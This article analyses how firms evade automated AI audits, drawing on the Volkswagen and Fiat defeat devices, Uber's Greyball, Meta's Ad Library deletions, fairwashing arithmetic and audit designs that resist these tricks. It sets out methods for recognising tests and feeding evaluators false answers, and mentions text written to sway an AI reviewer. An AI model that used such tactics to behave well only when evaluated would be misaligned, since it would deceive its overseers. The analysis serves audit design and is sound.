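# How audited firms evade automated AI audit and compliance tools, and which designs resist it

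## How an automated audit works and what the audited firm controls

An AI audit checks whether an AI system, or the company that builds or uses it, complies with a law or standard or matches the company's own claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, and gives assurance about them. An audit tool is software that gathers evidence and helps decide the result. The audited firm is the company whose system, records or conduct the auditor inspects.

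An audit can pass a firm that does not comply (a false pass), or fail or refuse to certify a firm that does (a false fail). Firms that break the rules want a false pass, and they usually hold most of the evidence. Burnat and Davidson (2026) point out in *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* that recent research on AI auditing mostly assumed an "honest-but-curious" firm, one that follows the agreed procedure even if it tries to learn what it can along the way. Emissions testers, malware analysts and tax inspectors gave up that assumption decades ago.

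### Two kinds of audit tool

Some audit tools test an AI system by sending it a batch of inputs, recording the outputs and computing a figure from them, such as an error rate or a difference in approval rates between two groups of people. Others use a language model to review a firm's technical documentation, code or business records and score them against a legal text. A firm has to change how its system behaves or what reaches the tool to fool a testing tool, but it may only need to reword a document to fool a reviewing tool.

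Automated review tools are attractive because manual review is slow and expensive. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates of up to two and a half days and €7,500 for assessing one system under the EU's AI Act. The researchers produced 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional systems, which three legal experts and ten language models each scored from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the experts' median on all but 7 excerpts. OpenAI's o3 mini leaned strongly towards passing, scoring above the median on 54.2% of excerpts and below it on only 1.7%. When told to be harsh and critical, another model, GPT-4o, leaned less towards passing but also agreed less with the experts.

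All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the error sizes are out of date. The bigger limitation is that a language model wrote the benchmark's excerpts, and they were not meant to deceive the reader. A firm that drafts its file with the reviewing tool in mind could cause larger errors than the benchmark measures.

### The five steps, and a lender that goes through them

An audit has five steps: setting the scope, collecting evidence, running the checks, reaching a verdict and applying a consequence. In an invented example, a European consumer lender with a turnover of €400 million uses a credit-scoring model to decide most loan applications. The lender hires an audit company and will show the report to its national authority. The auditor allows approval rates for two groups of applicants with matching finances to differ by at most five percentage points. In the lender's daily business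 they differ by nine, so any pass would be a false pass.

The scope is the set of systems, versions, data, people and time periods that the audit covers. The auditor can hardly define it without the lender, because only the lender has a full list of what it runs. Suppose the lender has four models: a credit score, a tool that sorts customers for marketing, a tool that values collateral, and one that monitors existing loans for signs of default. The European Commission's published examples classify credit scoring for consumer loans and mortgages as "high-risk", the AI Act's category for uses that carry extra duties, and place the other three outside the credit-scoring category. But the marketing tool stays outside only if its output isn't used to assess anyone's creditworthiness. The lender knows whether the credit model uses that output, but the auditor has to find out.

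Next the auditor collects evidence. The testing tool submits several thousand made-up applications in pairs, identical in income and debts but different in details that suggest which group the applicant belongs to. This is a black-box audit, in which the auditor sees only inputs and outputs. The lender issues the account that the tool uses, limits how many queries it can send per hour, logs each one, and decides which copy of the model answers. The lender has even more control over what the reviewing tool receives, because its own staff write the technical file.

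Black-box evidence can still reveal a lot. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, imagine an insurer whose auditor sends in test applications and finds that customers in certain parts of town get consistently higher prices. The cause is old accident data from a time when more young drivers lived there, but the auditor learns this only after gaining access to the insurer's systems and development practices. The test applications revealed the pattern because the insurer's system treated them like real ones, which an auditor without inside access has to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside evaluators of the leading AI models get only black-box access, though deeper access has its own problems.

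The auditor's software then runs the checks. The lender does not normally touch this software, but it often knows the metric and the threshold in advance. It also supplies definitions that affect the result, such as whether someone who abandons the form halfway counts as an applicant. A statistician could defend either definition, but if the lender's website discourages one group from finishing the form, leaving out those who abandon it makes the measured gap smaller.

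Reaching a verdict in an automated audit still takes judgement. In the benchmark by Marino and colleagues, the human experts disagreed most sharply about a credit-scoring system. Three experts rated how well its documentation met the act's article on risk management, and gave it 1, 5 and 5. When experts disagree this much, a false pass or a false fail is hard to prove. The lender can also influence the verdict, because it picked the audit company, will probably see the draft findings, and can contest them. Brundage and colleagues want firms to have a structured chance to correct factual errors, which is fair, but a firm can use the same meeting to argue that a fail should be a pass.

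In the last step, the lender either keeps its model or, if it failed the audit, must retrain or withdraw the model and may face a fine. It continues to change the system after either verdict. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43*, but the lender's own engineers are the first to decide whether a change is substantial. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

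### Routes to a false pass

A firm that wants to exploit this control has several ways to do it:

- It can recognise the test and make its system behave well for as long as the test lasts, as some carmakers did with defeat devices.
- It can answer the auditor's queries with outputs that its working system would never have given.
- Content that would count against the firm can stay hidden from an automated scanner, or the firm can add text meant to sway an AI reviewer.
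- By narrowing the scope, the firm can leave the offending system, version or group of customers outside the audit.
- Under repeated monitoring, it can choose when and what to report, so that the bad figures fall where nobody looks.
- It can shift a misstatement from an entry that the tool can cross-check to one that it cannot, a habit well known to tax authorities.
- It can swamp the tool with more material than it can process, which works only if an unfinished check counts as a pass.
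- And it can fabricate the evidence outright, or rely on an auditor who depends on its fees and would rather not look closely.

### Optimisation, obstruction and fraud

A firm can change its behaviour in response to an audit without evading it. If the lender reads the auditor's metric, finds its nine-point gap and retrains the model until the gap is four points for all applicants, the audit has achieved its purpose. A more cynical lender might close the gap only for the kinds of application that auditors tend to send. This is also optimisation for a known test, and if the lender conceals nothing, it may not break any audit rules, but its model may still discriminate unlawfully.

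Obstruction means keeping evidence from the auditor by delivering logs late, blocking the test account, or deleting records. Fraud means knowingly giving the auditor a false picture to win a pass.

Actual conduct often fits more than one of these descriptions. Suppose the lender sends all traffic from business partners, including the auditor's, to an older, more stable version of its model that happens to have a smaller gap. Engineers do this for good reasons. It could be an innocent setting that nobody thought to mention, carelessness, or a fraud that a manager ordered, and the auditor would receive the same outputs in each case. The cases differ in who knew and what they told the auditor.

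Zweers, Dey and Bhaumik (2025) argue in *The AI-Fraud Diamond* that opaque AI systems make fraud much harder to prove. Proving fraud depends on proving intent, and when nobody can trace how a model reached an output, an auditor struggles to tell a fault from deliberate manipulation. Their evidence is preliminary, based on interviews with auditors from two of the Big Four firms, but the argument does not depend on it.

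EU law partly avoids the problem, because an authority can fine some AI providers for a false answer without showing that anyone meant to lie. The text on the European Commission's *Article 101* page allows fines for negligent as well as intentional conduct by providers of general-purpose AI models (those that serve many purposes, like the models behind chatbots). The offences include supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information and failing to give access for an evaluation.

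### What the law now requires

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit every year, as Burnat and Davidson note. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor those systems throughout their lifetime. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the Act for general-purpose models, and national authorities enforce it for other AI systems in their countries. New York City requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring tools.

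The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test a model, require the provider to reduce risks, impose fines and have a model withdrawn from the market. According to the Commission's *Article 92* page, it may appoint independent experts and request access through a programming interface or to the source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also allows access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and to everything the provider's own employees can reach, and it requires the provider to make sure that no technical constraint materially impedes the evaluation. The Commission may also order the provider to switch off logging that would record its testing, so that the provider has less chance of learning to recognise test queries and evade the evaluation.

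The European Commission says it plans to start with technical dialogue with providers and use these formal powers only when dialogue is not enough.

The lender faces much less scrutiny. For credit scoring, Article 43 requires the provider to assess its own system through internal control, with no outside body involved. The requirements this assessment covers apply only from 2 December 2027, under the amending regulation published in July 2026 on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database. A private lender's model already in use by then stays exempt until its design changes significantly, so a lender can lawfully avoid the new requirements by launching early and making only minor design changes.

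### When evasion pays

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of deterrence in 1968, in *Crime and Punishment*. An offender compares the gain from an offence with the penalty, discounted by the chance of escaping it. If G is the gain from breaking the rule, F the fine and p the chance that the authority detects the breach and imposes the fine, a firm that cares only about money will comply when

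p × F > G.

Suppose the unfair model earns the lender €10 million more than a fair one would, and the fine is €15 million. Then p must exceed 10/15, or two thirds. If the authority also confiscates the gain, the lender loses F + G, or €25 million, when caught, and p need only exceed 10/25, or 40%.

The €15 million is a realistic ceiling. *EU AI Act Decoded*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, puts the maximum fine for breaching a provider's duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The €15 million applies to the lender because 3% of its turnover is only €12 million. The maximum for supplying misleading information to a national authority is €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. For the lender, that fine alone would be smaller than a €10 million gain, even if detection were certain. Under the amended act, the lower of the two figures applies to "small mid-cap" companies,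 so one with a turnover of €100 million would risk at most €3 million for breaching a provider's duties. Orders to withdraw a model and the loss of customers add to the penalty, though it is hard to say by how much.

Two thirds is also hard to reach, because p is the product of several probabilities. Suppose the authority examines half of all lenders, its tool finds the gap in 80% of the guilty ones, and 90% of the resulting cases succeed. Then p is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the fine would have to exceed €27.8 million to deter the lender. If the lender finds a trick that halves the tool's success rate, p falls to 0.18 and the necessary fine doubles to €55.6 million. The lender can therefore afford to spend a lot on the trick.

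Making the tool stricter also produces more false fails, which reduces the benefit. If an honest firm has a chance q of a wrongful fine, complying costs it q × F on average, and the condition for compliance becomes (p − q) × F > G. With q at 10%, the lender complies only if p exceeds about 77%. A stricter setting that raises p and q by the same amount does not change the incentive to cheat.

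## Behaving differently when tested

When a regulator publishes its full test procedure, any laboratory can repeat the result and every firm has the same target. But firms also learn what the inspection will look like, and some carmakers used that information to build cars that could detect the test. Engineers have since analyzed the software in those cars, so this way of cheating is unusually well documented.

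### How Volkswagen's software detected the test

Before selling a new model, a carmaker has to show that the car stays within the limits for pollutants such as nitrogen oxides (NOx), which damage the lungs. In the laboratory, the car's wheels turn in place on a set of rollers called a chassis dynamometer. A driver follows a prescribed speed for every second of the test. The American city cycle lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 kilometres. The speeds, laboratory temperature and other test conditions are public.

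Hardly anyone drives to work on that schedule, so time and distance are enough to tell most real trips from a test. In 2017 Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, reconstructed how Volkswagen used these two figures. The engine control unit, the computer that manages fuel injection and much of the exhaust treatment, stored several pairs of curves that traced official tests. For a car t seconds into a test, a pair gave the shortest and longest distance, L(t) and U(t), that the car could have covered. If d(t) is the distance it had really covered, the trip still matched that test as long as

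L(t) ≤ d(t) ≤ U(t)

had held at every moment so far. Once the trip had strayed outside every pair of curves, the software left test mode.

Volkswagen's software ran in test mode by default. If it mistook a real trip for a test, the car ran clean for a while, which did the company little harm. Only mistaking a test for a real trip could expose the company. As Contag and colleagues point out, such a detector can be crude as long as it never makes that second mistake. General Motors relied on a single signal in its Cadillacs between 1991 and 1995, which was whether the air conditioning was on. Official tests at the time ran with it off. When a driver switched it on, the engine moved to a richer fuel mixture, which cured a stalling problem but pushed carbon monoxide over the limit. General Motors paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

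Outside test mode, Volkswagen's software could change the amounts of fuel injected and exhaust gas fed back into the engine. Feeding exhaust back lowers NOx but produces more soot, which wears out the particulate filter. New York's attorney general alleged that under normal load the filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles, when the standard required 120,000. Feeding back less exhaust made the filter last longer, but some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx.

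Volkswagen's detector grew more elaborate. Documentation from 2005 and 2006 shows no test curves, versions from 2007 had five pairs, and by 2009 there were seven. Some Passat software from December 2014 had ten, a few of them so loose that a single pair fitted ten official tests. Loose curves also fit many real trips, so this version also checked whether the driver had turned the steering wheel more than 20 degrees, which nobody needs to do in a test on rollers. California's regulator was already investigating Volkswagen's emissions by then.

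Fiat Chrysler's 500X used a much simpler method. Its catalyst traps NOx and has to purge itself every few minutes, which uses fuel. Contag and colleagues found two sets of rules for when to purge, labelled "homologation" (official approval) and "real driving" in the technical documentation. The homologation rules stopped applying 1,600 seconds after the engine started, and purges then became less frequent. The standard European test of the time lasted 1,180 seconds, so the car could keep purging frequently throughout a test without having to detect one. In February 2016 the company had denied that its diesels could detect a laboratory test or run their emission controls only during one.

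### Reading the firmware

Contag and colleagues wrote a program, CurveDiff, that searches for devices like Volkswagen's in firmware, the software built into a car's control unit. CurveDiff analyzes the firmware without running it. It translates the machine code into a form that makes data flow easier to trace, and finds every lookup of a value on a stored curve. It then searches for pairs of lookups that take the same time as input but use different curves, and whose results the code uses as lower and upper bounds on one quantity. Finally, it extracts the two curves and checks whether any published test cycle, converted from speed to distance, fits between them.

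The program does not rely on the names programmers chose, so renaming a variable would not have hidden the device. The result is also hard to explain away. Many odd engine settings can have an innocent purpose, but it is difficult to think of one for storing the outline of a government test.

The researchers ran CurveDiff on 963 firmware images, mostly from Volkswagen's own portal for repair shops. It finished analyzing 924 (the paper's introduction says 926) and flagged 406 as containing a potential defeat device. In 333 of the 406, at least one pair of curves was active. In the other 73, the manufacturer had switched the check off by setting every curve to values that no trip could match. The researchers also confirmed that the result of the check changed the settings for feeding exhaust back into the engine in 247 images. An analysis took under two minutes on average, at least a hundred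 times faster than a session on the rollers.

These figures count software versions, not cars or excess pollution. The researchers did not run the flagged versions in vehicles, and they matched versions to models partly from parts dealers' websites, which are not always right. They also relied on internal documents and files that car-tuning enthusiasts trade online. They checked these against the firmware where they could, but could not be sure all were genuine. The main weakness is that CurveDiff finds only devices that compare a trip with stored curves. It would have missed Fiat's timer, which the researchers found by hand, and would miss a device that used only temperature or air pressure.

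Volkswagen and Fiat both bought the control unit from Bosch. Contag and colleagues found no sign that carmakers wrote any of its code. Bosch wrote the functions, and each carmaker set the numbers that switched them on and tuned them. The researchers call this strong evidence that Bosch created both devices and that the carmakers enabled them. A lender that buys its credit-scoring software from a vendor is in a similar position. The vendor could supply a setting with an innocent name, the lender could turn it on, and an auditor who examined only code written by the lender's staff would miss it.

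A neural network is harder to inspect than other software because its weights contain nothing as easy to read as a stored curve. But a firm can treat an auditor's queries differently without training the model to do so, by using the ordinary code that decides which model answers each request. An auditor can read that code much like other software.

### Measuring on the road

Contag and colleagues knew what to look for because Volkswagen had already confessed. The evidence that led to the confession came from road tests. In 2013 engineers at West Virginia University, funded by a research group called the International Council on Clean Transportation, drove three diesel cars on Californian roads with portable analysers connected to the exhaust. The two Volkswagens passed when tested on rollers in a laboratory, but on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American NOx limit, depending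 on the route, and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, which made it hard to argue that no diesel could.

For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed its cars' high emissions on the road on technical faults and unusual driving conditions. It recalled cars in December 2014 for a software update, but California's regulator tested them again and found little improvement. Regulators could not tell from road tests whether the cause was a defeat device, a broken part or a hard route. Only the company knew. It admitted to the device in September 2015, only after American regulators had made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesels without a proper explanation.

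Regulators then changed the tests. Within days of the confession, the US Environmental Protection Agency told all carmakers that it would add tests under conditions it would not announce in advance. The EU added a drive on public roads to its approval procedure, starting with new models in September 2017. Traffic, hills and weather make each drive different, so software can't recognise the test by matching a single stored speed profile. The road test at first allowed up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for NOx, partly because portable analysers are less precise, and the EU later lowered the factor to 1.43.

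The new tests came with a duty to disclose software. American rules already required carmakers to describe any feature that changes how the emission controls work, but Volkswagen left its device out. The EU introduced a similar duty in 2016. A firm willing to build a defeat device will readily leave it off a form, so disclosure does little to detect cheating. It helps once a regulator has found an undisclosed feature, because the omission is itself a breach and the regulator can act without first working out what the feature was for.

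Fiat Chrysler's American business was an early test of the combination. The agency's new tests showed high NOx from about 104,000 Jeep and Ram vehicles, and its investigators then found at least eight undisclosed software functions. The agency issued a notice of violation in January 2017, and the American subsidiary pleaded guilty to criminal conspiracy in 2022. In Europe, roadside measurements have found much lower NOx from diesels that passed the on-road test than from the previous generation, although prosecutions and bad publicity also pushed carmakers to cut emissions. Carmakers can still design for the on-road test, because it specifies ranges for temperature, altitude and trip length. But those ranges cover far more of ordinary driving than the roller test did, so a car that keeps emissions low only within them still does so most of the time.

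### When is a design for the test unlawful?

On 10 July 2026 the High Court in London ruled on a claim over older diesels, brought by about 1.6 million people against a long list of carmakers. The lead defendants were Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Renault, Nissan and Peugeot-Citroën. The trial examined 20 sample vehicles from 2012 to 2017. According to the full judgment (High Court, 2026), the claimants alleged 40 defeat devices but said that only about seven detected the test, as Volkswagen's had. They said the rest were settings that made the emission controls work well in the test and less well outside it.

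EU law, which Britain inherited, defines a defeat device as a design element that senses things like speed or temperature and makes the emission controls less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect to meet. In *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), the High Court judge Sara Cockerill read this definition narrowly. According to the summary published with the ruling, a defeat device must sense some feature of the test or its boundary, and its purpose must be to make the controls work better when it does. Weaker controls on the road are not enough, although on a natural reading the definition covers any setting that weakens them there. Both sides accepted that the cars in the case did not have to meet the laboratory limits outside the laboratory.

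Most of the allegations failed on this reading. Two devices, which between them affected three of the 20 vehicles, did not survive it. Constable (2026), in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and others*, a later judgment on what should happen next, explains how both worked:

- The Mercedes device changed the temperature at which the engine's coolant was regulated. It responded to air temperature, oil temperature and atmospheric pressure, and it ran on a timer. For a car that started within the test's temperature range, the timer lasted slightly longer than the test. Mercedes' engineering expert had no credible explanation for this, and few documents survived to supply one.
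- The Peugeot-Citroën device split the main injection of fuel in two. Cockerill accepted that its primary purpose was to reduce noise and soot, which is legitimate. But the conditions that triggered it coincided with the motorway section of the test, and on a real road it operated for one second.

In both cases Cockerill inferred the device's purpose mainly from when it operated, without needing a confession or an incriminating email. Timing can also help an auditor who receives odd outputs and cannot tell an innocent setting from a fraud. If a setting is active for almost exactly as long as the test, and hardly ever otherwise, that is strong evidence that it is meant for the test.

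Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026) notes that Cockerill did not find that the Mercedes device made the emission controls less effective. A device could therefore be unlawful without proof that it did any harm, and a setting that raised emissions on every winter morning could be lawful because it did not respond to the test. This reading makes software analysis of the kind that Contag and colleagues did more useful to a claimant than road measurements. But Cockerill was sceptical of using software analysis to prove that a setting reduces effectiveness. She held that a claimant will usually need test data as well as a desktop study to prove this, and none of the methods for isolating one setting's effect on NOx entirely satisfied her.

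The judge also made findings in case a higher court rejects her narrow reading, which helped the carmakers. Under the claimants' broader reading, Peugeot-Citroën would have lost on three of six alleged devices instead of one, and Renault and Nissan would each have lost on four of eight instead of none. Mercedes would still have lost on one of ten. By the claimants' count, 12 of the 20 vehicles would have contained an unlawful device.

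The broader reading is closer to EU law. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice treated software as a defeat device when it fed less exhaust back into the engine whenever the air was colder than 15°C or warmer than 33°C, whether or not anyone was testing the car. Leigh Day (2026), a law firm for the claimants, says that Cockerill declined to follow several of that court's decisions, as British judges may since Brexit, and that British law now differs significantly from the law in much of Europe. Both readings are defensible. A carmaker has to choose settings for every temperature, and if every compromise counts as a defeat device, honest engineers cannot know in advance what the law allows. But a rule that forbids only test detection lets a firm meet the standard in a narrow set of conditions and ignore it everywhere else.

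Constable postponed the damages trial for every lead group except Mercedes, and Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing* reports that the company argues motorists suffered no loss. A court needs more evidence before it can decide the claims for breach of contract. Cockerill refused permission to appeal on 8 October, according to Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026), so the claimants have to ask the Court of Appeal directly, and their lawyers say they will.

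People who write rules for AI audits face the same choice of definition. A lender could close the gap in its approval rates only for the kinds of application that auditors send, without any part of its system detecting an audit. A rule modelled on Cockerill's reading would allow this. To forbid it, the rule would have to set a standard for real decisions as well as for the test.

### Uber's Greyball

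A firm can also identify inspectors and treat them differently from other users. In March 2017 *The New York Times* revealed that Uber had used a program called Greyball to evade officials in several cities where it had started operating without permission. Inspectors there posed as passengers to gather evidence. Uber's staff tagged accounts that showed signs of belonging to officials, such as being opened near a government office or using a payment card from a police credit union. The app then showed these users nonexistent cars or no cars at all, and drivers who accepted their requests could get a call telling them to cancel.

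The clearest figures come from Portland, Oregon, where the transportation bureau concluded that in December 2014 Uber had tagged 17 accounts, 16 of them belonging to government officials, and had denied 29 ride requests from the bureau's enforcement officers in two weeks. Uber told the newspaper that the program denied rides to people who broke its terms of service, including people who meant to harm drivers and "opponents who collude with officials on secret 'stings'". Within days it said it would stop using Greyball against regulators.

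Part of that defence is true, since Greyball did have other uses. Most online services have software that treats suspicious accounts differently, and they have good reasons to keep it. A bank blocks what look like fraudsters, and an AI provider limits users who seem to be copying its model with thousands of automated queries. An auditor's account can easily look like either. A firm may therefore already have all the software it needs to give auditors a false picture, and could do so by accident. Finding such software proves little unless the auditor also knows which accounts the firm tagged and what the firm knew about their owners.

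An inspector can avoid this kind of detection by using ordinary phones, payment cards and addresses that have no link to the office, and by changing them often. Officials in Portland had apparently not expected a company to investigate them. The European Commission can order a provider not to log the Commission's tests, which has the same aim but only helps if the provider obeys. An account that the provider cannot identify as the auditor's protects the auditor either way.

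### Meta's Ad Library

Meta worked out what regulators searched for when they checked for scam advertising, and did not need to know who was searching. Reuters described internal Meta documents about scam ads on Facebook and Instagram in an investigation of 31 December 2025, which Carrier Management republished. In 2024, Japanese regulators were angry about fake investment schemes and fake celebrity endorsements, and Meta feared they would force it to verify every advertiser's identity. Its staff had noticed that the regulators judged progress by typing keywords into the Ad Library, Meta's public database of advertisements. One document called this a "simple test" of the company's effectiveness.

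Meta staff identified the keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used most to find scams, repeatedly ran the same searches, and deleted the fraudulent ads that appeared. They found fewer than 100 in the last week of the effort and none in its last four days. A prominent legislator said publicly that fraudulent ads were already decreasing. Japan did not impose the verification rule. Meta then added the method to a "general global playbook" for other markets, including the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. The playbook included a list of keywords for each country that was "meant to mimic what regulators may search for".

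Meta denies deception. Its spokesperson, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the company removed the ads from its platforms as well as the library, and that fewer scam ads in the library therefore means fewer on the platforms. He also said that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year.

The first point is correct, and it separates this case from Volkswagen's and Uber's. Meta showed the regulators nothing false. Each deletion removed a real scam, and nobody would have had reason to object if the company had cleaned up its whole platform as thoroughly. But the deletions made the regulators' searches unrepresentative of the rest of the platform. Suppose a platform has a million ads, 20,000 of them scams, and the regulators' favourite keywords find 1,000 of those scams. If the company deletes only those 1,000, the share of scams on the platform falls from 2% to 1.9%, but the regulators' searches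 no longer find any. According to the documents, staff wanted to manage the "prevalence perception" of scams and to make problem ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Stone's figure on user reports is better evidence of real progress, because users don't confine their complaints to the regulators' keywords. However, it is still Meta's own figure, and it reflects everything the company did against scams that year, not only these deletions.

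In the documents, Meta also estimated that verifying all advertisers would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue, which was $164.5 billion in 2024, by up to 4.8%. A team that reruns searches costs far less. Taiwan, however, required platforms to verify every advertiser and threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's entire profit in Taiwan, and Meta complied. An advertiser's identity check is also much harder to fake than a page of clean search results.

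Regulators could have protected their searches by changing the keywords without notice. A better fix is to draw a random sample from the full set of ads instead of using the company's search box, so that the company can only improve the result by removing scams in general. Taiwan's government now runs its own AI system to scan ads on Meta's platform and reports that investment scam ads have fallen by 96%. It introduced the scanner alongside mandatory verification and a public complaints portal, so it is unclear how much of the fall is due to the scanner.

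### Making the inspection look like ordinary use

Volkswagen could predict or detect inspections from the shape of the test, Uber from the identity of the inspector, and Meta from the content of the queries. Removing one of these signals leaves the others. Anonymous accounts, for instance, would not have helped the Japanese regulators, because Meta was watching for their keywords. Cryptographic methods can hide the content of some audit queries, and a secret schedule hides the date, but neither makes a made-up loan application look more like a real one.

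An auditor can deter cheating without hiding the test perfectly. Like Volkswagen's software, a careful cheat treats every doubtful case as a test, so the more real cases resemble the test, the more often the firm has to behave. In the earlier example, the lender faced an expected fine of 0.18 × €15 million = €2.7 million, against an extra profit of €10 million. If it has to use the fair model for every application that might come from the auditor, and a share s of its real applications look that way, its extra profit shrinks to (1 − s) × €10 million. Cheating stops being profitable when this falls below €2.7 million, which requires s to be above 73%. At a share of 30%, the extra profit is still €7 million, well above the expected fine. This assumes that the extra profit is spread evenly over all applications. If most of it comes from applications that look nothing like a test, the test has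 to resemble real applications even more closely.

A share of 73% would be hard to reach with invented applicants. A real borrower has a credit history, an address that appears in other databases and a bank account with years of transactions. An invented applicant has none of these, and a lender that runs routine credit checks would notice. The auditor can recruit real people to apply instead, but this is slow and costly, and the applications appear on their credit files.

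The lending equivalent of a road test is to measure the decisions the lender has already made about real customers. If the test applications show a gap of four percentage points and last year's loans show nine, that is the kind of discrepancy that exposed Volkswagen. As with the cars, there may be an innocent explanation, such as a real difference in finances that the matched pairs had removed. The auditor has to rule this out by comparing applicants with similar incomes and debts. The lender can't detect this kind of test when making its decisions, because it made them before the auditor chose which ones to examine. However, the auditor has to rely on records from the lender's own database, whereas a regulator can measure a car's exhaust directly.

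## False answers to an auditor's queries

If a firm knows which queries are the auditor's, it can get a false pass by running its ordinary model and changing a few of the answers before sending them. It knows this whenever the auditor announces the audit. Researchers call this fairwashing when the changes make an unfair system look fair. The term also covers doctored data samples, the subject of *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025).

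Lenders have falsified fairness data without any AI. Bank of America's loan officers have to ask mortgage applicants about their race, ethnicity and sex. The US consumer finance regulator, the CFPB (2023), found that hundreds of them, if not more, skipped the questions and falsely recorded that applicants had declined to answer, over more than four years ending in late 2020. Without those details, nobody can compare how a bank treats different groups. The CFPB ordered the bank to pay a $12 million penalty and to start recording and auditing phone applications, so that it could check the forms against the recordings. The CFPB ended the order in June 2025, after the bank had met its terms.

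There is less evidence about AI systems. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues cite researchers who found a mismatch between TikTok's official data interface and its public one during the 2024 European elections. Such a mismatch can be a bug, but the researchers could detect it only because they had two interfaces to compare.

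### How few answers decide the verdict

Suppose the auditor sends n queries, n₁ about people in one group and n₀ about people in the other. Let p₁ and p₀ be the shares of each group that the system approves. The demographic parity gap is the difference between them:

d = p₁ − p₀

The auditor sets a tolerance, ε, and passes the firm if |d| ≤ ε. For the lender in the earlier example, ε is 0.05 and the true gap is 0.09.

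Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, work out how many answers a firm has to change. Say group 1 has the higher approval rate. Turning one of its approvals into a rejection lowers p₁ by 1/n₁. Turning one rejection in group 0 into an approval raises p₀ by 1/n₀. Either way, one change shrinks the gap by at most 1/n_min, where n_min is the size of the smaller group in the audit set. To bring the gap down to the tolerance, the firm therefore has to alter at least

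m = (|d| − ε) × n_min

answers, rounded up. With 400 queries split equally, n_min is 200. If the gap exceeds the tolerance by 0.01, then m = 0.01 × 200 = 2, so two false answers out of 400 turn a fail into a pass. The lender has an excess of 0.04 to hide, which takes eight.

A larger audit does not change the proportion. With 4,000 balanced queries, the lender has to alter 80 answers, which is still 2%.

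### Why one source of answers is not enough

A firm that sees the queries and knows the fairness measure can look for a set of answers that passes. If it finds one, the auditor receives answers that a fair model might have given. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that an auditor with no other source of information cannot distinguish these answers from a fair model's, as long as they are consistent with each other. Repeating a query does not expose the firm, because it can store its first answer and give it again.

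Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested whether false answers can be detected. They trained 1,500 small classifiers and falsified some answers by substituting the model's answer to a similar input that it had classified the other way with about the same confidence. They then trained neural networks to spot the false answers, and scored them by how often they rated a false answer as more suspicious than an honest one. Guessing scores 0.50. Detectors given only yes-or-no answers stayed at about 0.50, even with 1,400 queries per model and the largest detector. Adding the model's raw score raised the result by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer by another 0.06, and the first hidden layer (closest to the input) by another 0.05. The total of about 0.69 is better than guessing but far from proof. Internal data is also harder for a firm to fake,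 since it must invent many consistent numbers instead of one word.

Choosing questions cleverly does not solve the problem either. *Under manipulations, are there AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Tredan and Taïani, 2024) studies a firm that answers fairly during the audit, then deploys a different model that repeats those answers but can answer all other questions differently. The paper proves that when models are flexible enough to fit almost any pattern, no method of choosing questions does significantly better than choosing them at random. For most types of model, the switch also reduced accuracy only slightly.

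Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much unfairness such a firm can restore. Let M be the number of decisions the firm would have to reverse to make the gap in approval rates between two groups as wide as possible, B the number of audited cases, and s the size of the larger group. The firm can widen the gap by at least (M − B)/s, however well the auditor chooses its cases. Suppose 10,000 people are split into two equal groups, with half of each group approved. M is then 5,000, because the firm would have to approve the 2,500 rejected people in the favoured group and reject the 2,500 approved people in the other. After an audit of 400 cases, the firm can still widen the gap by at least (5,000 − 400)/5,000, or 92 percentage points.

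This is a bound on what an audit can rule out, not a forecast, since no lender wants to approve everyone in one group and almost nobody in the other. It also assumes a model that can memorise any pattern of decisions. When Verma and colleagues tested ordinary models on three datasets about students, borrowers and criminal defendants, the gap widened by less than the bound. Larger audit sets reduced the increase but did not eliminate it.

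### Comparing two sources

The auditor can check the firm's answers against what its customers see. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues designed a test that allows for errors in matching the two sets of records. The auditor collects answers through the official audit interface, checks some of them against the public interface, and counts the mismatches. If the matching method has an error rate of e, an honest firm produces about e × N mismatches in N checks, and a dishonest firm produces more.

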